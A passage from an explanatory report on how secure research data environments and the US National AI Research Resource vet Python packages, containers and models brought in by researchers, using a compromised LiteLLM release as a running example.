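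The controls are mainly meant to stop data from leaving, and they only partly stop malicious code. If the LiteLLM release from March 2026 ran in such an environment, it could read the hospital letters but couldn't send them to the attackers' server. Malicious code could still falsify the student's results, or hide patient data in a file that she later exports.

### The Turing Institute's five tiers

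The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, develops the Data Safe Haven, open-source software for setting up these environments on Microsoft's cloud. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules behind it and sorts projects into five tiers, according to the data and what the researchers plan to do with it. The institute's *Built-in technical controls* gives the current settings for all but the highest tier, which the software doesn't yet support.

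| Tier | Typical data | Python and R packages | Outbound internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public, or intended for publication | Anything, directly from the internet | Open |
| 2 | Records with names replaced by codes, if experts are confident that nobody can be identified | Anything on PyPI or CRAN, the main R registry | Blocked |
| 3 | Personal data, or coded records that might still identify someone | Approved packages only | Blocked |
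| 4 | Data whose disclosure could endanger people | Approved packages only, in the 2019 design | Blocked |

For Tier 2, Arenas and colleagues recommended a full mirror of the package registries, no more than six weeks behind the originals, with critical security fixes let through early. The delay works like a cooldown on an open cluster and has the same drawbacks, so they wanted to keep it short. The current settings also allow a proxy instead of a mirror, and the proxy may have no delay.

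Arenas and colleagues call the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 the most significant in the model for researchers' productivity and the institution's risk. They expect outsiders to try to break into Tier 3 environments. Hospital letters contain many names and personal details that are hard to remove reliably, so the student's project would probably belong in Tier 3.

### Thirty-six entries for one fine-tuning job

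The approved list is a plain text file with one line for each package, including every dependency. In an example from the Alan Turing Institute's *Managing allowlists*, a user who wants three R packages needs eight entries.

AI libraries need more. Suppose the student asks for Transformers 4.46 and PyTorch 2.5.1, both from late 2024, on a Linux machine with Python 3.11 and an Nvidia GPU. With the dependencies of that time, the entries are:

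```
For Transformers (17)
  transformers  huggingface-hub  tokenizers  safetensors  numpy  regex
  pyyaml  packaging  filelock  tqdm  requests  fsspec  typing-extensions
  certifi  charset-normalizer  idna  urllib3

Further entries for PyTorch (19)
  torch  triton  sympy  mpmath  networkx  jinja2  markupsafe
  and 12 Nvidia libraries
```

Some of these, such as NumPy, would probably be on the list already. Arenas and colleagues also recommend installing PyTorch in advance because it is hard to set up, which would leave at most 17 entries. For whatever is missing, the Alan Turing Institute's *Software approval policy* describes this procedure:

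1. The student opens a request on the project's GitHub page. She explains what the package would let her do, what the alternatives are, whether it is the most widely supported choice, and what risks it or its dependencies might bring.
2. A member of the Data Safe Haven team reviews the request and accepts it or explains the refusal.
3. If the answer is yes, someone proposes a change that adds the packages and their dependencies to the default list, and the team approves the change.
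4. The administrators of each running environment decide whether to adopt the new list.

This involves at least three people, and the policy sets no deadline for any of them. The team does aim to accept requests unless a security concern outweighs the benefit.

The list can also become incomplete without anyone changing it. In 2025, `huggingface-hub`, which downloads models, began to require another package, `hf-xet`. The student's list would have allowed the new `huggingface-hub` but not `hf-xet`, so pip would have failed or fallen back to an older version until somebody added `hf-xet` to the list.

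To use code that isn't on PyPI or CRAN, such as a colleague's GitHub project, the student gets temporary permission to upload it to a storage area outside the environment. Staff then revoke that permission, review the code and make it available inside as read-only files. At Tier 2, the lead researcher can authorise this alone, but at Tier 3 an independent referee must also authorise it. If the software needs administrator rights, an administrator has to install it.

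Installing software is easier before the project starts, while the machine still has internet access and holds no data. But researchers then have to know in advance what they will need. Participants at a 2022 meeting of people who run these environments described this as a problem at the Alan Turing Institute, according to the UK TRE Community's *How best to whitelist software packages for secure environments* (2022). They also called maintaining the list of approved packages cumbersome, because each package has many versions and each version has different dependencies.

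### Requesting a model

The student also needs the model itself. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) sets out the procedure for this in *Requesting files into the TRE*. She emails the centre from her work account, copying in the project's lead researcher for approval. She says that the file is a trained model, and states whether it contains information about individuals and whether she is authorised to bring it in. The staff then arrange a suitable transfer. They may approve a simple file in one to three days, but a model or piece of software "may take significantly longer". Such requests often involve several HIC teams, according to the centre's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*.

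HIC requires file contents to be readable so that staff can confirm they include no personal records. Staff can read a model's settings and chat template, but they can't tell what the model has memorised by looking at 14 GB of weights. HIC's questions also focus on data protection, so they might not reveal a pickle file that runs code.

The *LC LLM model download decision guide* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, covers that risk. Users must check where a model was developed and whether its files could run code, and the guide recommends plain weight files from trusted sources. It forbids DeepSeek's models in any format because of a government rule about the developer. A secure data environment would need to check both a model's origin and its files.

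According to Meta's *Download machine learning models*, researchers on its platform can use approved models from Hugging Face and open a support ticket to request others. Because Meta keeps a list of approved models, one review can serve many projects.

### How long researchers wait

Other environments have different rules. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of many British patients, lets researchers install packages from PyPI, conda and CRAN themselves, or bring in containers. Its *How to request software installation within the Research Environment* recommends these routes wherever possible. Staff handle requests only for the remaining software, and when they refuse one, it is usually because of the licence or because they can't get the software to work.

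NHS England offers only approved packages in its environment for health service records. Its *Installing software packages* tells users to email the service desk if they need another package, and rules out copying anything directly from GitHub. The rules are even stricter at Genes & Health, a British genetics study, where only administrators can install software, according to its *How to get new software installed*.

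| Environment | Can a researcher install a new PyPI package? | Time the operator gives for requests |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, Tier 2 | Yes | No request needed |
| Turing, Tier 3 | Only from the approved list | No deadline |
| NHS England | Only from the approved list | No deadline |
| Genes & Health | No, an administrator installs it | A few days to a week |
| Genomics England | Yes | Two weeks as a target for other software, but sometimes several weeks |

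These times are operators' targets and estimates, not measurements. NHS England's *Secure Data Environment roadmap* (2026) calls the time it takes to add packages a "current issue" and promises to shorten it. The roadmap's change log names 26 packages that staff added between April and December 2025, including `janitor`, a common R package for tidying data. The log doesn't give request dates, so readers can't use it to calculate waiting times.

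The best count comes from a single project. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* (Iveson and Deary, 2019) records the researchers' work in a secure room in Edinburgh between March 2017 and June 2018. They filled in seven forms to get specialist R packages, then two more to get the packages' missing dependencies. Some packages didn't work with the installed version of RStudio, a program for writing R code, so the researchers filled in a tenth form for a newer version. They didn't record how many days each form took.

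Package requests were also a small part of the researchers' trouble. In the same project, they planned two larger studies with census data and still had no access to the data after 34 months, a delay that faster package approval would not have shortened.

*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that, once researchers had access to their data, they found imports and outputs the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the work. That category includes everything that goes in or out, so the finding doesn't show how much of the frustration comes from software.

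### Abandoned methods, staff time and workarounds

The only evidence for the other burdens is testimony. *Unlocking the potential of the UK 100,000 Genomes Project*, an account by researchers who used Genomics England's environment, reports that staff had to check every script before import, so users tended to adapt the tools already there instead of bringing in more suitable ones. This is probably the most serious harm to science and the hardest to measure, because researchers who give up on a method don't submit a request for it.

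Researchers may also complain about delays less than the delays warrant. At another meeting in 2022, recorded in the UK TRE Community's *Managing software/package install and licences on secure environments without internet access* (2022), one participant said they "put up with the limitations" because they had no other way to get the data. Others said complicated software placed a huge burden on administrators. Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, encourages long-term projects to build their own containers and import them, which shifts much of the work to researchers.

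Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, interviewed 22 people who run secure data environments, mostly in the UK. Of the 19 environments, 12 let researchers import both code and data, and three allowed only code. Staff usually checked imports by hand, with help from virus scanners and test runs in an isolated system. The operators said that repeating these checks after every small change to a program could take a lot of time, but the study doesn't report how many hours.

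Even under a generous policy, packages can go out of date if the server that supplies them doesn't work. The UK Data Service's SecureLab had long-lasting trouble with its R and Python package server. Staff set up a separate R collection, which they updated weekly, and fixed the original server in spring 2024, according to Gyimes's *SecureLab User Experience Survey*.

Arenas and colleagues worry most about what they call a "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher gets round a rule to save time, for instance by copying the data to her own laptop. Excessive restrictions could therefore make the data less safe. This is plausible, but they assume it in their design and offer no count of such breaches. None of the operators whom Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed reported an incident serious enough to notify the authorities. That is only mildly reassuring, because an operator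 might not find out that a researcher had copied data to a laptop.

### What a reviewer can judge

A reviewer who gets the student's request can't read the source code of 36 packages, some of which contain hundreds of thousands of lines. Arenas and colleagues recommend judging packages by properties that are easy to check, such as the number of developers and users, whether the source code is public, and how often new versions appear. These properties measure reputation, and LiteLLM would have done well on all of them in March 2026, including release frequency.

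Reputation is still useful against some attacks. If the student mistypes a package name and an attacker has registered the misspelled name, the approved list blocks it. The review also has a purpose unrelated to malware. Anyone can upload any file to PyPI, so a researcher could publish a table of names and addresses there as a "package", install it inside the environment and use it to identify patients. The Turing's policy lists this among the risks the review should prevent.

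However, the Turing's list covers packages by name, not by version. If a reviewer had correctly approved LiteLLM before 24 March, and the environment had used a proxy without a delay, a student who requested the newest version that day would have received the stealer.

The UK TRE Community has created a shared register that can close this gap. Each entry records a package's name, an approved version, and the dates of approval and any withdrawal. But approving versions takes much more work. If each of the student's 36 packages had a new release every two months, reviewers would face 216 decisions a year. Environments could share those decisions through the register if enough of them took part. The organisers planned a workshop on the register for December 2023, but the UK TRE Community's *Package allow lists* (2023) notes that the workshop did not take place.

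Reviewing packages by reputation most hinders researchers who use unusual methods. A statistical package written by one retired professor may be exactly what a project needs, but it has few users and rarely changes. An attacker would gain little by taking it over, yet it looks worse to a reviewer than LiteLLM did.

### Strict lists or monitored exits

Operators disagree about whether the lists are worth this trouble. The UK TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023) records a meeting that year at which some argued that if an environment's exits are secure enough, it doesn't matter what comes in. Researchers could then use any package or language model without asking. Participants also pointed out that a list can't stop a malicious user, who could write the same harmful code inside the environment.

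That objection applies to dishonest researchers. An honest student wouldn't write a credential stealer, but she might unknowingly install one, and a shorter list makes this less likely. In its own policy, the Turing presumes that researchers are trustworthy and rates the risk from outside packages as low because the environment has other protections. Its list is therefore an extra layer, and the case for it depends on how well the environment controls what leaves it.

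Checks on the tables and graphs that leave these environments protect personal data fairly well. Most operators in the interview study require each published figure to cover a minimum number of people, often five or ten. A malicious package could encode some patient data in a harmless-looking table or image, but participants at the 2023 meeting thought it unlikely that anyone could smuggle out thousands of records this way. The checks are much worse at catching false results, because staff look for personal information and don't repeat the analysis.

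Trained models are much harder to check. Nine of the 22 people Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed said checking algorithms and software was very challenging, partly because someone can hide records in a model's weights. A poisoned training library could hide them without the student's knowledge, and she would then export the data herself. Only two of the 22 used automated tools to check exports.

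A package server that works as a proxy can also leak small amounts of data. It has to pass requests on to PyPI, and malicious code could use those requests to send information out. A full mirror inside the environment avoids this, and an approved list greatly limits it.

It probably makes most sense to choose the rule according to what a project will export. If it will export only tables and graphs, a full mirror with a delay of a week or more, on machines that no other project shares, gives researchers nearly all the packages they want. The delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, whereas a list of approved package names would not have. If a project will export a model, a short list of reviewed versions is worth the extra work, because staff checking the export are unlikely to find data hidden in the model. Participants at the 2023 meeting discussed a similar division between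 environments that allow any software but strictly control what leaves and environments that allow only listed software.

The student's project is of the second kind because she wants to export a model she trained on hospital letters. Among the operators in the interview study, five allowed researchers to export AI models, eight prohibited it, and five were open to considering it in future. She should find out which rule applies before she requests 36 packages.

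## The US National AI Research Resource: who answers for the software

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers machines and services from many organisations, each with its own rules, whereas a secure data environment has one operator who decides what researchers may bring in. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making NAIRR permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models in its first two and a half years.

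### Who runs NAIRR and how researchers get access

In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), under a five-year, $35 million award. The centre will run the national portal, support users and coordinate the providers, the organisations that supply machines, software or services.

NSF's 2025 call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, makes the resource's operating centre responsible for "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources", but the call's list of milestones gives no date for them. The call also rules out funding the centre to buy or run researchers' computers, or to hold competitions for new resources.

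The providers vary widely. These are some of those that Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, listed in January:

| Kind of resource | Examples |
|---|---|
| University clusters | Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh, Vista at TACC, DeltaAI in Illinois |
| Research clouds | Jetstream2, Chameleon |
| National laboratory | Argonne's testbed of AI processors |
| Commercial clouds | Microsoft Azure, IBM, Voltage Park |
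| Models over the internet | Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq |
| Tools | Hugging Face, Weights & Biases |

The cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA were "on pause" at the time.

To get access, a research team goes through four steps:

1. The lead researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, which includes the software the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month.
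3. A committee with a member from every provider matches the project to a machine, which may not be the one the team requested.
4. The team hears the result within three months, and the provider then takes one to three weeks to set up its access.

The team must use its allocation within 12 months. It can also request a start-up allocation for up to three months of testing on one resource. The review criteria cover the project's feasibility and the team's experience, but not the security of its software.

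### What the software workshop recommended

In December 2024, more than 120 people met at Argonne National Laboratory, at the request of NSF and the Department of Energy, to discuss what software NAIRR should offer. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF/DOE Workshop on NAIRR Software* (Papka, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes difficulties much like the student's. Each cluster has its own rules for scheduling, containers and libraries, and keeping an environment consistent is a burden even with tools such as Spack.

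The report suggests agreeing on a "minimum viable" set of software as a common base. NAIRR could supply ready-made containers and build on E4S, a tested collection of scientific software that users can install through Spack. It could also award badges to software that follows agreed practices, including those for security.

In the closing panel, one speaker wanted NAIRR to define clear roles and oversight for the software supply chain. The report's six final recommendations mention security only in general terms and don't make anyone responsible for checking software. They concentrate on using existing tools, supporting new hardware and helping beginners.

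The organisers surveyed people at the pilot's annual meeting in February 2025. Respondents named access to infrastructure as their biggest difficulty, followed by documentation, then scaling models and improving performance. Software setup and security ranked lower. This is weak evidence that setup is a minor problem for NAIRR's users, because most respondents called themselves AI experts and already belonged to the pilot's community. Less experienced users might rank the difficulties differently. The survey does support the idea of a common base, since nearly twice as many respondents used PyTorch as used the next most popular tool, Hugging Face.

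### One project on two machines

The student might test her fine-tuning job on Bridges-2 with a start-up allocation, and the committee might then give her time on Vista for the full project. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends choosing one resource unless a project needs several, but the matching process can still lead to such a move.

Bridges-2 has x86 processors, while Vista's Grace Hopper chips combine a GPU with an ARM processor. Programs compiled for one type don't run on the other, so her SIF file from Bridges-2 won't run on Vista. She needs an ARM image with its own hash and signature. Her lock file can work on both machines if it lists hashes for the x86 and ARM versions of each package. The model is the easiest part, because a safetensors file has the same bytes and signature everywhere.

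NAIRR doesn't appear to have published a software policy that covers all its providers, although a federal task force outlined a security framework for it in 2023. The nearest thing to a common rule is ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). ACCESS is the NSF programme that allocates time on many research computers, including some of NAIRR's. The policy doesn't mention NAIRR, so it may not cover every NAIRR allocation. Where it applies, it divides the work like this:

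| Task | What the ACCESS policy settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the base image | Nothing specific | The student checks it, unless the provider supplies or restricts images |
| Checking Python packages | Nothing specific | The student checks them, unless the provider runs a mirror |
| Checking the model | Nothing specific | The student checks it |
| Protecting credentials | Users keep them private, and lead researchers remove people who leave | Each provider issues and cancels its own |
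| Reporting an attack | Users report any suspected breach immediately | Each provider decides whom to warn |

The policy adds that people use the resources at their own risk, and it forbids them to let "automated processes not initiated by you" use their accounts. A credential stealer in a Python package is arguably such a process, but the policy doesn't include guidance to help the student recognise one.

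Lead researchers have to vet the people on their projects but not the software those people install. Under TACC's own policy, the lead researcher manages the project's users and service accounts and can appoint others to help. The student's supervisor could therefore be responsible for closing an account after a poisoned package steals its key, even if he has never logged in to Vista.

Some providers instead limit the damage a malicious package can do. The software company Red Hat describes a NAIRR partnership with IBM and the Mass Open Cloud, a shared research cloud, in which each project can have its own section of the cluster and its own network. A malicious package can still read whatever its own project can read, as with Lincoln Laboratory's separation of users.

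### Who warns the student

Suppose a researcher's environment on Bridges-2 contained the March release of LiteLLM, and the malware in it stole the key she also uses for Vista. If the staff in Pittsburgh discover this, they can close her account there, but only TACC can block the key on Vista. The ACCESS policy allows cooperating organisations to share log data when necessary for security. It doesn't require providers to warn each other, and it sets no deadline for telling users.

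Guo (2024) names two obstacles to sharing: institutions often work in isolation, and they can't discuss some security information in public. After the LiteLLM attack, clusters wrote their own notices, which varied in detail. A NAIRR user with accounts at three providers might get three notices or none.

The operations centre is well placed to fix this because it will be in contact with every provider, and the pilot already has a shared ticket system for requests from researchers and providers. The call for proposals lists the centre's communication duties, which include announcing new resources and policies and publicising research results, but not sending security alerts. Adding alerts would take little extra work, though somebody would need to be on call, since most known malicious releases stay online for only a few hours.

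### What NIST asks for

NIST has published two documents on the security of research clusters. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) gives the field a common description of a cluster's parts and the threats to each. SP 800-234 is the overlay that contains the controls, and its draft required no integrity checks on users' own software. The final version is dated 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*.

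An overlay adapts a general list of security controls to one kind of system. This one starts from NIST's "moderate" set, meant for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and adjusts 60 controls for clusters. Guo and colleagues offer it as guidance that organisations can adopt and customise.

The overlay therefore doesn't bind a NAIRR provider unless a law, an agency's rules or the provider's own agreement requires it. Federal agencies must apply NIST's controls to their own systems, but a university cluster that NSF supports with a grant generally isn't a federal system. NIST is also a NAIRR partner, but NSF describes NIST's contribution as expertise on governance, risk management and testing. The operations centre could make the overlay a condition of joining NAIRR. Even then, judging by the draft, somebody would still have to check the student's image, packages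 and model.

### Admission according to authority

A rule for the software that users bring in would have to treat a plotting script differently from a program that holds cloud credentials. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) proposes scoring each artifact from 0 to 3 on four points:

- **Authority:** what the artifact could do where it runs. A test in a sandbox gets 1, and a program that controls production systems gets 3.
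- **Identity:** how exactly the institution knows which file it has. A moving tag gets 0, a hash gets 2, and a hash with a signature or similar evidence can get 3.
- **Route:** how the artifact arrives. A direct download gets 0, and an internal mirror gets 2.
- **Removal:** how quickly the institution can find and block it. An institution with no record of where the artifact is gets 0, and one that can block it centrally gets 2.

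The institution may admit the artifact directly if the lowest of the last three scores is at least as high as the authority score. Otherwise it has to close the gap, reduce the artifact's authority or refuse it. The paper gives these examples for companies:

| Artifact and use | Authority | Identity | Route | Removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public package in a production system | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
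| Public image as the base of a production system | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model with custom code, serving users | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The same rule can be applied to the student's PyTorch package, which she has pinned by hash. Suppose one cluster lets her download it straight from PyPI and keeps no records, while another has a mirror and can block packages centrally:

```
first cluster     authority 2    identity 2, route 0, removal 0    gap 2 - 0 = 2
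second cluster    authority 2    identity 2, route 2, removal 2    gap 2 - 2 = 0
```

The package has the same identity score on both clusters because her lock file records the same hash on each. The other two scores depend on the cluster, so a good result at one provider may not hold at another.

The rule also gives researchers a way to use unusual software. If the student runs an unfamiliar model in a container with an empty home directory and no network connection, its authority drops to 1, and much weaker controls are enough.

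However, nobody has yet shown that the scores work. One person assigned them all, mostly from public documents about company practice, and the paper only proposes a trial with 40 to 60 cases and independent scorers. The authority score may also be too coarse for a research cluster, where a plotting library and an agent framework both run with all of the student's permissions and would probably both get a 2.

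Using only the lowest score can also hide useful improvements. A mirror with a week's delay would have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases out of the first cluster, but the cluster's gap would still be 2 until it could also find and remove packages. Conversely, a malicious image with a valid signature can score well on all three controls and still steal a key before anyone removes it.

### One check for everyone or one for each machine

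With common requirements, providers could avoid repeating one another's work. Suppose it takes a day to check and test a new PyTorch image. Ten providers working separately would spend ten days on every release. If the operations centre arranged one check for x86 and another for ARM, and each provider then spent an hour on a test run, the total would be just over three days.

A common check also has drawbacks. One wrong approval would affect every provider, as a malicious change in EESSI's shared repository could. Providers also have different GPU drivers, container programs and data. The same image needs tighter restrictions in an environment for medical records than in a class on image recognition. The centre has limited power to enforce its rules, because it doesn't own the machines and companies contribute their services voluntarily. Some companies might leave if the requirements were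 expensive.

The scores for the two clusters suggest dividing the work between the operations centre and the providers. The centre could publish a few base images and lock files for each processor type in a registry with fixed tags, like SOTERIA's. It would list their hashes and the date they were last checked. Providers would accept these checks without repeating them, but decide for themselves what an image may connect to and which data it may read. Researchers could still bring other software under each provider's rules. A few duties should be the same everywhere, such as passing on a warning within hours and cancelling a stolen key.

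### Small institutions and repackaged work

Any such requirements would be hardest for institutions with few staff to meet. A large centre can assign someone to run a mirror and keep an inventory, but a college with one administrator might have to rely on a larger centre's mirror or stop offering its machine through NAIRR.

Teaching is a particular problem because NAIRR expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to be the students' main source of technical help. Dahan's example is a class of 150 that uses notebooks from the company Vocareum during the term and GPUs on Jetstream2 for the final project. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, the instructor would have to follow two providers' advice and find out which students had installed the compromised package. If the class used one checked environment that the students couldn't change, the providers could replace it for everyone.

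The main burden for research teams is repackaging software. A student who spends two weeks building and testing an ARM image loses about 4 per cent of a 12-month allocation, but 15 per cent of a three-month one. She may also have to repeat earlier experiments, as after any rebuild. A team with its own software engineer can handle this more easily than a student working alone. Participants in the 2024 workshop proposed adding small amounts to existing grants for user support, and some of that money could pay provider staff to convert widely used images once for everyone.
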